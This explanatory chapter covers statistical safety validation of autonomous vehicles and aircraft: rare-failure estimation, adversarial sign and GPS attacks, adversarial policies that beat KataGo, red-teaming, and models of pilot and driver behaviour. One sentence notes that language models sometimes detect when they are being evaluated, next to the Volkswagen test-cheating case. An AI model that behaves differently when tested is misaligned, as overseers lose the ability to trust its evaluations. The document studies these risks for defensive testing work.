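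If each simulation takes a lot of computing time, testers can replace most of them with predictions. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fit a statistical model that predicts whether the system will fail under untested conditions. Their algorithm runs new simulations where the prediction is uncertain, where it changes from pass to failure, and where failures seem likely in service. They then calculate the probability of failure from the model's predictions. The same simulations also reveal individual failures, including the most likely one.

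They used the method on a neural network that detects runways, varying the aircraft's distance from the runway and its angle of approach. In 2023 the method supplemented the US aviation regulator's certification process for the learned components of an autonomous cargo aircraft. The runway test varied only two inputs, which is few enough to explore thoroughly. The shuttle scenario with the child has new values at every step of the run, so gaps between simulations would be much harder to fill.

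### What the experiments achieved

The table compares some of the main results with plain simulation. The error reductions are calculated from the mean squared errors that Sinha and colleagues report.

| Study | System | Gain over plain simulation |
|---|---|---|
| O'Kelly and colleagues | Learned driving system on a simulated motorway | 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events |
| Sinha and colleagues | Rocket landing in gusty wind | Squared error 108 times smaller with equal runs |
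| Sinha and colleagues | Learned controller steering a racing car from images | Squared error about 5 times smaller with equal runs |
| Arief and colleagues | Automated car following a human driver | 400 seconds instead of 3.7 months |
| Feng and colleagues | Simulated car on a two-lane motorway | 91,000 tests instead of 190 million |
| Feng and colleagues | Real car on an urban test track with virtual traffic | 117 tests instead of 21 million |

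These gains can't be used to rank the methods, because the systems and measures differ and the possible gain grows as failures get rarer. The smallest gains are for the two systems that steered from images. Adaptive methods can also do worse than plain sampling. In another experiment by Sinha and colleagues, splitting had more than twice the squared error of plain sampling on a small learned controller that failed only in a thin, oddly shaped set of starting conditions. Other researchers had formally verified that controller for a vehicle starting at rest, but with a small random starting speed it failed about once in 60,000 runs.

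The racing experiment shows why these estimates are useful. Two learned controllers had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but the one with the higher average was two to three times as likely to have a disastrous run. Plain sampling with the same number of runs couldn't detect this difference.

Feng and colleagues provide the best check of whether crash rates can be estimated accurately with far fewer simulations. Their simulated drivers behave normally most of the time, and a neural network controls when one of them does something dangerous. This raised the crash rate on the simulated motorway about 20,000-fold, from 1.6 in 10 million tests to 3.2 in 1,000. After the results were weighted to correct for the added danger, the total crash rate and the rates for different types of crash matched those from 234 million ordinary simulations within the margin of error.

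A variant of their training method produced more and more crashes as training progressed, but the resulting test environment underestimated the crash rate. A high number of simulated crashes is therefore not enough to show that a sampler is good, because the crashes also have to represent the ones that ordinary traffic would cause.

The researchers then put a real car on two closed tracks, where it responded to virtual traffic. The estimates reached the target error margin of 30 per cent after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Nobody can make 21 million physical test drives to check the second estimate, so the evidence for its accuracy comes from the simulations. The test counts also leave out the work of training the virtual traffic, although the team reused one trained environment for a second driving model and still got a speed-up of about 1,000 times.

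### The assumed conditions and the simulator

All these methods estimate the failure probability for a given distribution p(x). *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), for example, defines the crash rate as an average over a distribution of natural driving. If the distribution is wrong, a more efficient method will still converge to the wrong failure probability.

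The estimated probability of a rare failure is very sensitive to such errors. In the example with one failure region above 5, if the disturbance's true standard deviation were 1.1 instead of the assumed 1, the failure probability would be 27 in 10 million instead of 2.9, but the sampler's reported error would still be 10 per cent. Even if the distribution is normal, 200 observations give its standard deviation only to within about 10 per cent. They also contain almost no information about disturbances near 5, so the shape of the distribution there is mostly an assumption.

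O'Kelly and colleagues learned their distribution from public videos of American motorway traffic and trained a set of models to imitate the drivers. They state that the resulting probability is meaningful only to the extent that such a distribution can be learned. Feng and colleagues varied other vehicles and the road layout but not the weather, so their crash rates do not measure the effect of rain. If an enemy chooses the conditions, there is no fixed distribution to learn.

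A partial remedy is to calculate P for several plausible distributions and report the range. For the shuttle, a range from 3 to 27 in 10 million would be more informative than 2.9 in 10 million with an error of 10 per cent. With importance sampling, testers can often reuse the same runs, because changing p(x) changes only the weights. Sinha and colleagues also suggest looking for the worst case within a set of distributions close to the assumed one, and checking for conditions that the model didn't include once the system is in service.

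The reality gap affects these estimates too, and a search can increase its effect. An optimiser lowers the safety score in any way the simulator allows, including by exploiting its errors. If replayed cars can't brake for the shuttle, for example, the search will soon produce rear collisions. Reweighting the runs can't restore real failures that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

### Certified upper bounds

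Testers most often protect against missed regions by combining several samplers, as Corso and colleagues did in their 2022 work, so that each can specialise in a different kind of failure. They can also compare methods, because a missed region makes an estimate too low and a much higher estimate from another method is therefore a warning. Arief and colleagues reasoned this way in their car-following experiment, where the true crash rate was unknown, and concluded that two of the simpler methods had underestimated it. But agreement between methods doesn't prove that their estimates are right, because they may all have missed the same region.

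Another precaution is defensive importance sampling, which draws some runs from ordinary conditions. If half the runs come from p(x), no weight can exceed 2, so a single unusual run can't dominate the estimate. In the example with two failure regions, however, this sampler would still reach the region below −5 only about once in 7 million runs.

Arief and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound on P instead of an estimate. They assume that if a disturbance causes a failure, every more extreme disturbance does too. If the shuttle stops in time with 0.2 seconds of extra delay and 10 per cent less grip, then under this assumption it also stops with any smaller delay and any smaller loss of grip. One safe run therefore rules out failures in a box of conditions. Their method collects these boxes, uses a neural network to draw a simpler boundary around the remaining conditions, and finds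 the most likely points in every part of the region inside that boundary. It then samples around all of these points to calculate the region's probability, which is an upper bound on P because the region contains every failure.

In their experiments with known answers, the bounds held even when the first runs came from a sampler that had missed a region. In one test the bounds were up to 2.5 times the true probability, which is a modest overestimate. The method's weak point is its assumption. In the car-following system, the lead driver's behaviour had 15 dimensions, but the evidence for the assumption was a set of plots covering pairs of the first five. The assumption fails for the shuttle described earlier, which drives slowly on ice but slides on leaves.

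Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, avoid assumptions about the shape of the failure region. They combine a sampler aimed at suspected failures with ordinary sampling, and derive an upper bound that holds with confidence 1 − β for any finite number of runs:

ε = Z + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

Z is the weighted estimate, V is the variance of the weighted results, and W is the largest possible weight. The last term allows for failures that the runs may have missed.

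In a cruise-control test, this bound approached the true failure probability much faster than a standard bound from plain sampling. The gain was small for a simulated drone because the learned failure region left out some failures. With a million runs, the new bound was 1.38 per cent and the standard one was 1.43 per cent, while the true value was about 1.37 per cent. Both systems failed in roughly one run in 100, so the experiments don't show how the bound performs for rare failures.

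The formula suggests that it performs poorly. In the example with two failure regions, if half the runs are drawn from ordinary conditions and the confidence level is 95 per cent, the last term alone is about 17/N. After 570 runs the bound is about 3 per cent, which is correct but more than 50,000 times the true probability. Reducing the bound to one in a million would take at least 17 million runs.

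A better formula could reduce that number, but not to a few hundred. A sampler that draws some conditions more often must draw others less often, so there is always a set of conditions with a probability of one in a million that the sampler draws at most once per million runs on average. If failures could be anywhere, ruling them out in that set takes about 3 million runs, the same number the 3/n rule requires with plain sampling. Any larger reduction depends on knowing something about where failures can occur. If a manufacturer claims a failure rate of one in ten million from a thousand simulations, the assessor should ask for the evidence of where failures can occur before looking at the margin of error.

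## Adversaries and conditions the tests did not foresee

A failure probability holds only while conditions occur in the proportions the testers assumed. An adversary can change those proportions by studying the finished shuttle, looking for conditions that make it fail, and creating them.

### Average case and worst case

Let F(x) be 1 if the shuttle fails under conditions x and 0 if it doesn't. The average-case measure weights each set of conditions by its probability in ordinary service:

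P_average = Σ p(x) F(x)

For the worst-case measure, the opponent picks an action a from the set A of everything they are able to do, and chance supplies the remaining conditions:

P_worst = max_{a ∈ A} Σ p(x) F(x, a)

The shuttle's ten factors give 1,048,576 combinations. Suppose all of them are equally common and exactly one makes the shuttle fail. P_average is then about one in a million, and at 1,000 trips a day the town can expect about one failure every three years. Now suppose an opponent gets a copy of the driving software and tries the combinations one by one in a simulator. On average they find the failing combination after about half a million runs. If they can recreate it in 99 attempts out of 100, by setting some factors and waiting for the others, the same shuttle fails on 99 per cent of the trips they attack.

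The town can't correct its estimate by including attacks in the average, because attacks have no stable frequency. If an opponent attacks one trip in 10,000, the overall failure rate rises about a hundredfold, to one in 10,000. But once people hear that an attack works, more of them may try it, and every shuttle with the same software has the same weakness. Importance sampling can't help either, because it needs a true distribution to reweight the results.

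If 100 combinations cause failures and engineers fix 99 of them, P_average falls by 99 per cent, but P_worst doesn't fall at all for an opponent who can find the last one. The repairs do lengthen the search, from about 10,000 runs to about 500,000. The increase may be smaller in practice, because an opponent can use the optimisation methods testers use for falsification.

A worst-case claim means little unless it specifies what A contains. If A includes ramming the shuttle with a lorry, every shuttle fails. Security engineers therefore write a threat model, which states what the opponent knows, can do and can spend. Proofs of local robustness are worst-case claims in which A contains only very small changes, such as changing each pixel by one brightness level.

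### Attacks on what the sensors receive

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes what its researchers called the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. They printed speed-limit signs with alterations designed to be hard for people to notice. The signs consistently misled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving, and the researchers didn't need access to the system's internals.

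Later measurements suggest that such attacks are real but less general than laboratory results implied. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on a range of commercial systems. Some worked every time against certain functions, but overall success was much lower than expected, probably in part because many commercial systems remember a sign after detecting it.

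Memory can greatly change how often an attack on sign recognition succeeds. As a rough illustration, suppose a car gets 20 independent chances to read a sign as it approaches, and an alteration hides the sign on 90 per cent of them. A car that remembers the sign misses it only if all 20 chances fail, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. But memory makes a fake sign more likely to succeed. If the fake fools the network on only 10 per cent of the chances, the car still has an 88 per cent chance of storing it at least once. Testing the network alone would therefore greatly overestimate the success rate of the altered sign and underestimate that of the fake.

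They would also miss what happens when the vehicle acts on its mistakes. *AD²* (2026) attacks the perception of end-to-end driving systems in closed-loop simulation, where errors can build up. Researchers had done very little testing of this kind before. The paper also proposes a detector that flags attacks, but an opponent who knows about a detector can try to evade it.

False satellite-navigation signals can mislead a navigation system without exploiting machine learning. Real signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower or imitate them. In 2013, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin sent false signals to a yacht in the Mediterranean, with the captain's permission. The signals made the yacht appear to drift, and when the crew corrected for this, they steered it off its true course without setting off an alarm.

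The Department of Defense guidebook warns that opponents can also disrupt or falsify data links, and that an autonomous system may have no operator to give the information a "sanity check". The yacht had a crew, but they relied on the same false position as the autopilot. An operator can catch this kind of deception only with independent information, such as a radar image or a view of the coast. Testers should therefore falsify one source at a time and see whether anyone notices that it conflicts with the others.

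### Opponents trained to beat Go programs

Some of the clearest evidence of how far average and worst-case performance can diverge comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. These programs could query KataGo's network about any position but couldn't inspect its weights.

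The researchers' first opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead through possible moves. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new opponent. It found a different weakness, luring KataGo into forming a large loop of stones and then capturing the loop.

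Training the new opponent took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, but the opponent won more than 97 per cent of their games when KataGo played at a superhuman setting. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of games when it searched 10 million positions per move. The opponent loses to amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat. Nobody could have predicted these results from ratings based on ordinary games. Human experts have since learned the opponent's strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

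*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. In one, KataGo's developer had already added positions from the loop attack to the program's training, and the original opponent no longer won any games. That opponent was then trained further against the defended program, with 8 per cent of the computing used for the defence, and won 92 per cent of games. A newly trained opponent found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones.

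The researchers then ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The final defender lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing, beat it in 81 per cent of games at a moderate search setting. The third defence replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a different type of network, but loop attacks beat it too.

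The defences helped somewhat, since some attacks became less reliable when the defender searched more deeply. But a tester who replayed only the original attack would have recorded the flaw as completely fixed. A proper test of a defence gives attackers a chance to adapt to the defended version.

How much of this carries over to vehicles is debatable. A Go program ought to be easier to defend than a vehicle, because an opponent can only place a stone or pass, and the program starts with an enormous advantage in skill. But the attackers could practice as much as they liked against a copy that never changed. Unless they had the software, someone attacking the town's shuttles would have to experiment in public and risk arrest. If an enemy might capture a weapon, its testers should assume that the enemy has a copy of the software.

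### Testing by independent attackers

Organisations look for such weaknesses by asking a separate group, often called a red team, to attack the system. The group should be independent because developers tend to test the attacks they have already defended against. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends repeated attacks with varied methods, simulated enemies that use AI, and checks on each layer of defence. Testers then work out what a successful attack would do to the mission. Red teams should keep testing the system after it enters service, when new weaknesses may appear.

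The Department of Defense manual requires live fire testing, which examines a system's survivability and lethality, to include several kinds of attack. Evasion manipulates a system's inputs to mislead it, for example by altering a road sign. Interrogation and extraction draw information out of the system. Data poisoning tampers with the data that developers use for training or testing. A test set split at random from poisoned data will contain the same tampering, which is another reason for testers to keep their own data.

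The guidebook also acknowledges that a simulated enemy may not behave like a real one. No data exists on how an enemy will fight in a future war, and rival states conceal their plans and mislead observers. A red team that uses last year's tactics can therefore give a commander false confidence.

Even with realistic tactics, a test in which every attack fails applies only to the attackers and budgets tested. Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts to send the shuttle through a red light, and all fail. By the 3/n rule, that team's chance of success is at most about 1 per cent per attempt. If the true chance were 0.5 per cent, all 300 attempts would still fail 22 per cent of the time, and an equally skilled opponent who made 1,000 attempts would have a 99.3 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The test sets no upper limit on a more skilled opponent's chance of success.

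A red team's report is much more useful if it includes the team's access, the methods it tried, and the time and computing it used. Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly by the computing it takes to train a winning opponent. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the computing needed, but a failed attack doesn't give a lower limit, because somebody else may find a method that needs less.

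Manufacturers can defeat a test too. Up to the 2015 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the full emissions controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. Researchers have recently found that language models sometimes detect when they are being evaluated. Performance can also differ between test and service without any intent to cheat, for example if a shuttle's network has learned to detect the test track's mannequins better than it detects people. Testers can look for such differences by making tests resemble ordinary use and comparing the results with logs from service.

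### Known and unknown scenarios

Most surprises on the road don't involve an adversary. The standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, either because the design can't cope with a situation or because people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. It divides scenarios into four groups, shown here with examples for the shuttle.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
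| Known | A cyclist crosses in daylight, and the shuttle stops in every test | The shuttle slides on an icy hill during a test |
| Unknown | A carnival float blocks the road; nobody has tested this, but the shuttle would stop | The network fails to detect a person in a Halloween costume, and nobody has tried it |

Engineers try to shrink both hazardous groups. For the icy hill, they can improve the shuttle or remove icy hills from its operational design domain, and then test again. They can't do either for the costume until they discover the problem by driving on real roads, running varied simulations or studying reports from service. Discovering it makes the hazard known, but the shuttle is no safer until somebody fixes the problem.

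ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, which fall under a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. A manufacturer can therefore comply with ISO 21448 without considering deliberately altered road signs.

No one can list the unknown hazardous scenarios, so the manufacturer has to argue that the risk from them is acceptably low. That argument requires some estimate of how much the tests haven't covered.

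### Estimating what remains unseen

One method comes from codebreaking. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea from his wartime colleague Alan Turing. Suppose the shuttle's engineers sort N trips by the kind of unusual event that occurred, with "nothing unusual" as one of the kinds. If n₁ kinds occurred exactly once, the probability that the next trip brings a kind nobody has seen is roughly

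U = n₁ / N

The reason is that exactly n₁ of the N recorded trips had a kind of event that appears in no other trip. Each of those trips would have been a surprise if it had come last.

Suppose that in 10,000 trips (N), 12 kinds of event occur once (n₁) and 7 occur twice (n₂). U is then 0.12 per cent, or about one new kind of event every 830 trips. An approximate 95 per cent margin is 1.96 √(n₁ + 2n₂) / N, which here is 0.10 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.22 per cent.

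The rate of new events also shows whether fixing them one by one will work. In each of two hypothetical towns, a hazardous surprise occurs on one trip in 1,000. The first town has 10 kinds of surprise, each with a probability of one in 10,000 per trip. After 100,000 trips, engineers have almost certainly seen and fixed them all. The second has 10,000 kinds, each with a probability of one in 10 million. After the same number of trips, engineers have fixed about 100 kinds, but the rate of surprises has fallen by only 1 per cent. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has warned that driving may resemble the second town. Engineers can use Good's estimate to tell the towns apart, because after 100,000 trips U is almost zero in the first and still about one in 1,000 in the second.

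Another method is to have two teams look for hazards separately and compare their lists. If one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, then the second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards, there are 60 in total. Together the teams have found 50 different hazards, so about 10 remain. But if the teams have similar training and look in the same places, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

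Both estimates depend on how engineers sort events. They will see more new kinds if they count sofas and ladders separately than if they count both as "object in the road". Good's method also includes harmless surprises unless the engineers separate them from dangerous ones. Its estimate holds only if future trips resemble past ones, so a new town, a new type of scooter or a software update can make it obsolete.

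Waymo's driverless fleet, the largest, was still failing in new ways in 2026. One NHTSA recall notice concerns software that could slow down for standing water on a higher-speed road and then drive into it. Another NHTSA notice concerns software that could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. While it worked on permanent fixes, Waymo tightened its weather limits in the first case and restricted freeway driving in the second. Narrowing the operating conditions is often the quickest response to a newly discovered hazard, because engineers can do it before they fully understand the fault.

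### Waymo and stopped school buses

A familiar scenario can still contain an unknown hazard. Drivers in Texas must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of why some of its cars didn't.

Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 the company released a version with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and the car drove on while children could still be crossing.

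Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case of the fault on 22 September. Prompted by media reports, NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). By then Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles, but nearly all of them came before the new version introduced the fault, so they couldn't have revealed it. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and later recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

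Neither the old feature nor the new prediction method was obviously dangerous alone. A list of road and weather conditions would not have included their interaction, so even thorough testing of everything on the list could have missed it. Simulating a school bus that kept its stop arm out long enough might have exposed the problem, and Waymo's account doesn't explain why its tests before release missed the problem.

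The correction may not have been enough. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry because most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. The correction may still have helped, because the fault had been widespread for only about two months before then, and investigators collected reports for much longer afterwards. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to record the offence.

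Waymo also told CBS News, in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, that it believes it does better than human drivers around school buses. It may be right, since human drivers in Austin at one time committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. An outsider would need to know how many stopped buses each group encountered to check this, and Waymo has said only that its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week nationwide.

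At least one of the later incidents happened differently, according to preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. It asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. A simulation in which the remote assistant always answers correctly would have missed this failure.

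## Modelling human behaviour inside a simulation

To catch failures like the remote assistant's wrong answer, testers must include the operator's mistakes and delays in the simulation. People can operate a simulator only in real time, which limits how many cases they can try. In one study of aircraft collision avoidance, a desktop computer simulated a million encounters of 90 seconds each in three to seven hours. Pilots would have needed almost three years without a break to fly them in real time. Fast-time simulation, which runs faster than real time, therefore needs an operator model, which is a set of rules and probabilities for what the person does and when.

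Aircraft collision avoidance is a good case for studying how much the model of human behaviour matters, because the pilot's task is narrow and regulators have defined a standard pilot model.

### Advisories and the standard pilot

All large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS II. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time until each one comes closest. It first alerts the pilots to prepare. If the danger remains, it issues a resolution advisory to climb, descend or change vertical speed, typically 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach. When both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two systems coordinate their advisories so that the aircraft move apart.

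ACAS Xa, the intended successor, gives much the same advisories but looks them up in computer-optimised tables. It is the airliner version of ACAS Xu, which is designed for uncrewed aircraft and whose small neural networks are a standard test for verification tools.

Safety studies count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. They summarise the benefit of a system as a risk ratio:

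risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it)

A ratio of 0.1 means that the system prevents nine in ten, and a ratio above 1 means that it makes flying more dangerous.

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, defines a standard pilot who responds 5 seconds after a first advisory and 2.5 seconds after any later one. The pilot then accelerates the aircraft up or down at 0.25 g, or 0.35 g if the system has reversed or strengthened its advice, until it reaches the advised vertical speed.

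Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, and one gets an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet a minute 25 seconds before they would meet. The standard pilot passes about 460 feet above the other aircraft. Each extra second of delay reduces the separation by 25 feet, so the pilot would have to wait more than 19 seconds after the advisory to pass within 100 feet.

This makes reaction time look unimportant, but some pilots don't respond at all. That contributed to a mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. Conventional studies allow for it by combining two sets of simulations:

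P = R × P_both + (1 − R) × P_one

R is the probability that a pilot responds, P_both is the probability of a near mid-air collision when both crews respond, and P_one is the probability when only one does. The formula leaves out encounters in which neither crew responds.

### Pilots who vary

*What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, 2023) replaces the standard pilot with simulated pilots whose behaviour varies. It uses sets of 50,000 encounters that would all end in a near mid-air collision if nobody acted, so the risk ratio is the share that still end in one. The study runs each encounter 20 times with different random sensor errors and pilot behaviour.

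The variable pilots have the same average delays as the standard pilot, but their delays follow a lognormal distribution with a long tail of slow responses. Their acceleration varies too. Some of these pilots always respond. "Reconsidering" pilots follow 90 per cent of first advisories and may change their minds at the next one. "Stubborn" pilots also have a 10 per cent chance of ignoring the first advisory, and if they ignore it, they ignore all the others.

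The table gives near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, with TCAS II first and ACAS Xa second.

| Pilots | Straight paths | Turns | Changes in vertical speed | Turns and changes in vertical speed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 0.01 / 0 | 21 / 0.5 | 18 / 16 | 39 / 34 |
| Variable, always respond | 0.2 / 0 | 23 / 3 | 23 / 21 | 46 / 49 |
| Variable, reconsidering | 12 / 14 | 39 / 31 | 47 / 43 | 76 / 95 |
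| Variable, stubborn | 111 / 103 | 134 / 119 | 163 / 154 | 195 / 211 |
| One standard, one never responds | 48 / 22 | 106 / 103 | 213 / 153 | 333 / 398 |

In the most complicated encounters, replacing TCAS II with ACAS Xa lowers the count for standard pilots from 39 to 34. Replacing standard pilots with stubborn ones raises the TCAS II count from 39 to 195. The pilot model can also change which system looks better, since ACAS Xa has the lower count in these encounters with standard pilots but the higher count with every other kind. However, the choice of system makes a large difference in encounters that involve only turns, provided that the pilots respond.

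The stubborn pilots' results for straight paths are easy to check. If each crew independently ignores advisories one time in ten, neither crew responds in 100 of 10,000 encounters, and all 100 end in a near mid-air collision. Exactly one crew responds in another 1,800 encounters, which adds about nine near mid-air collisions for TCAS II. The total of 109 is close to the simulated 111. The conventional formula, with R at 0.9, gives only about five.

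The large effect of the pilots comes mostly from the assumption that 10 per cent of them ignore advisories, and the evidence for that figure is mixed. In a survey of 3,800 pilots, crews did not follow about 11 per cent of advisories. In European radar data, 10 per cent of first advisories had produced no response or the opposite one after eight seconds, rising to 27 per cent for advisories to climb or descend. But the most common reason pilots gave for ignoring an advisory was that they could see the other aircraft or were already avoiding it. The modelled pilots who ignore an advisory simply continue on their course, so the simulation probably overstates the danger from this group.

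### Small errors and slow responses

Conventional studies also simulate each encounter once with perfect sensors, then add a random altimeter error to the final vertical gap. This works only if small errors have small effects. In one of Stroeve's encounters, only one crew responded. Because the sensor errors differed between runs, that crew received a TCAS II instruction to climb in one run and to descend faster in another. The aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart in the first run and 53 feet apart in the second.

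Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, compares the shortcut with simulations that include the altimeter errors from the start. Excluding straight encounters, where the risk was practically zero, the full simulations gave probabilities of a near mid-air collision that were 6 to 8 per cent higher for TCAS II and 10 to 63 per cent higher for ACAS Xa. The 63 per cent increase is small in absolute terms, from about 0.4 to 0.7 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters.

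The same paper describes an encounter in which a slow response was worse than none. With standard pilots, the two aircraft passed 659 feet apart. When the second crew ignored its advisories, ACAS Xa changed the first crew's advisory to a climb, and the aircraft still passed 450 feet apart. When the second crew responded late, its aircraft had only just begun to level off before the system issued an advisory to descend. By then the first aircraft was climbing towards it, and the two came within the limits for a near mid-air collision. Tests using only standard and unresponsive pilots would have missed the danger of a late response.

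Stroeve suggests that ACAS Xa may be more sensitive to such variation because its designers tuned it in simulations that omitted much of that variation. The optimisation also includes a model of how pilots respond. An approval test that used the same model would inflate the system's score, much as testing a neural network on its training images does, so the approving authority needs a pilot model from another source.

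These results aren't enough to show which system is better. Stroeve used a development version of ACAS Xa, put every encounter at about 12,000 feet and didn't weight encounters by how often they happen. Larger official studies used standard pilot responses and more realistic mixes of encounters. One of these studies found ACAS Xa 16 to 24 per cent safer when pilots follow the advisories and 47 per cent safer when one pilot doesn't. It also found that ACAS Xa issued about 60 per cent fewer advisories overall.

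### A response model from radar records

Pilots follow some advisories much more often than others. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, measured this with records from 20 radars around large American airports. They selected 80,955 encounters in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. A pilot counted as responding if the aircraft reached a vertical speed of at least 400 feet a minute in the advised direction within 15 seconds.

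Pilots responded only 56 per cent of the time, and only 7 per cent of the time when the aircraft was approaching one of two parallel runways and the advisory reversed its vertical direction. This is understandable, since nearly all of those reversal advisories were for a landing aircraft to climb, and pilots on parallel approaches can often see each other.

Londner and Moss then built a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each variable's probability depends on those that point to it. In their network, the probability of a response depends on the vertical speed, the horizontal distance to the other aircraft, whether the advisory is to climb or descend, whether it reverses the aircraft's direction, and whether the aircraft is on a parallel approach.

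The network was tested in nearly four million simulated encounters and compared with models that used average response rates. The estimated collision risk was highest when each encounter had its own response probability, because pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters where a response mattered most.

Using an average pilot response rate can understate risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of all encounters carry a 10 per cent risk if the pilot does nothing, the other half carry 1 per cent, and a response removes the risk. Pilots respond to 40 per cent of the high-risk encounters and 92 per cent of the low-risk ones, an average of 66 per cent. The true risk is (0.6 × 10 + 0.08 × 1) / 2, or 3.04 per cent. Applying the average response rate to both kinds of encounter gives 0.34 × 5.5, or 1.87 per cent, which is almost 40 per cent too low.

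The main doubt about the radar model is whether it applies to real emergencies. Most of the recorded encounters were fairly safe, while the simulated ones were designed to be dangerous. Pilots who ignore an advisory on a routine approach might well obey the same one when they are about to collide with an aircraft they can't see.

### A response model from experiments with drone pilots

A drone's remote pilot is harder to model because they make more of the decisions. A detect-and-avoid system shows which headings and altitudes would bring the drone too close to other traffic. The pilot chooses a manoeuvre and, unless the warning is urgent, asks air traffic control for permission.

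Guendel, Kuffner and Maki (2017), in *A Model of Unmanned Aircraft Pilot Detect and Avoid Maneuver Decisions*, built a model of these choices, mostly from an experiment with 27 drone pilots. It imitates what pilots do without trying to represent how they think. At each decision it draws three things at random:

- **Timing.** The pilot takes 5 seconds on average to react, 11 to get permission and 3 to enter the command. An urgent warning removes the 11 seconds.
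- **Direction.** The pilot usually prefers the smaller of the suggested left and right turns, with a probability of 80 per cent, and always does if they differ by more than 40 degrees. A similar rule picks a climb or a descent. The pilot then chooses between turning and changing height, with odds that depend on how agile the drone is.
- **Size.** Pilots add a margin to the suggested manoeuvre. When they choose the smaller turn, they exceed the minimum by 30 degrees on average.

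If the conflict continues, the modelled pilot can manoeuvre again after a further delay.

In 38 cases across the experiment's 18 encounters, the real pilots came closer to other traffic than the rules allow, and the model predicted about 34. This is encouraging, but the team had used data from the same experiment to build the model, and an accurate total can hide errors in individual encounters. The pilots did worst when an aircraft turned towards them. The model did substantially better in those encounters, apparently because it reacted sooner, so a safety study that used it would underestimate their risk.

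In a demonstration with a million encounters and perfect sensors, the model gave a risk ratio of 0.039. About 44 per cent of the remaining near mid-air collisions happened in encounters that would have been safe if the pilot had done nothing.

Small changes to a modelled pilot can also produce strange behaviour. In *Remote pilot modelling for evaluation of ACAS Xu*, Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean simulated two drones whose pilots followed ACAS Xu's guidance exactly. With a total delay of 14.5 seconds, the drones passed each other. With 4.5 seconds, they kept swerving away from each other and back, and hadn't passed when the simulation ended. The modelled pilots turn back towards their route as soon as the guidance allows, whereas a real pilot or controller would probably notice the pattern and break it, so the result doesn't show that slow pilots are better. The model has up to 40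 adjustable parameters, so a study that uses it needs to publish their values.

Models of drivers need the same scrutiny. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) fitted a published driver model to each of 3,279 lane changes that people made on motorways. When run in the same situations, the fitted model crashed or left the road in 41.7 per cent of them. A tester who filled a simulated motorway with such drivers would learn very little about the vehicle under test.

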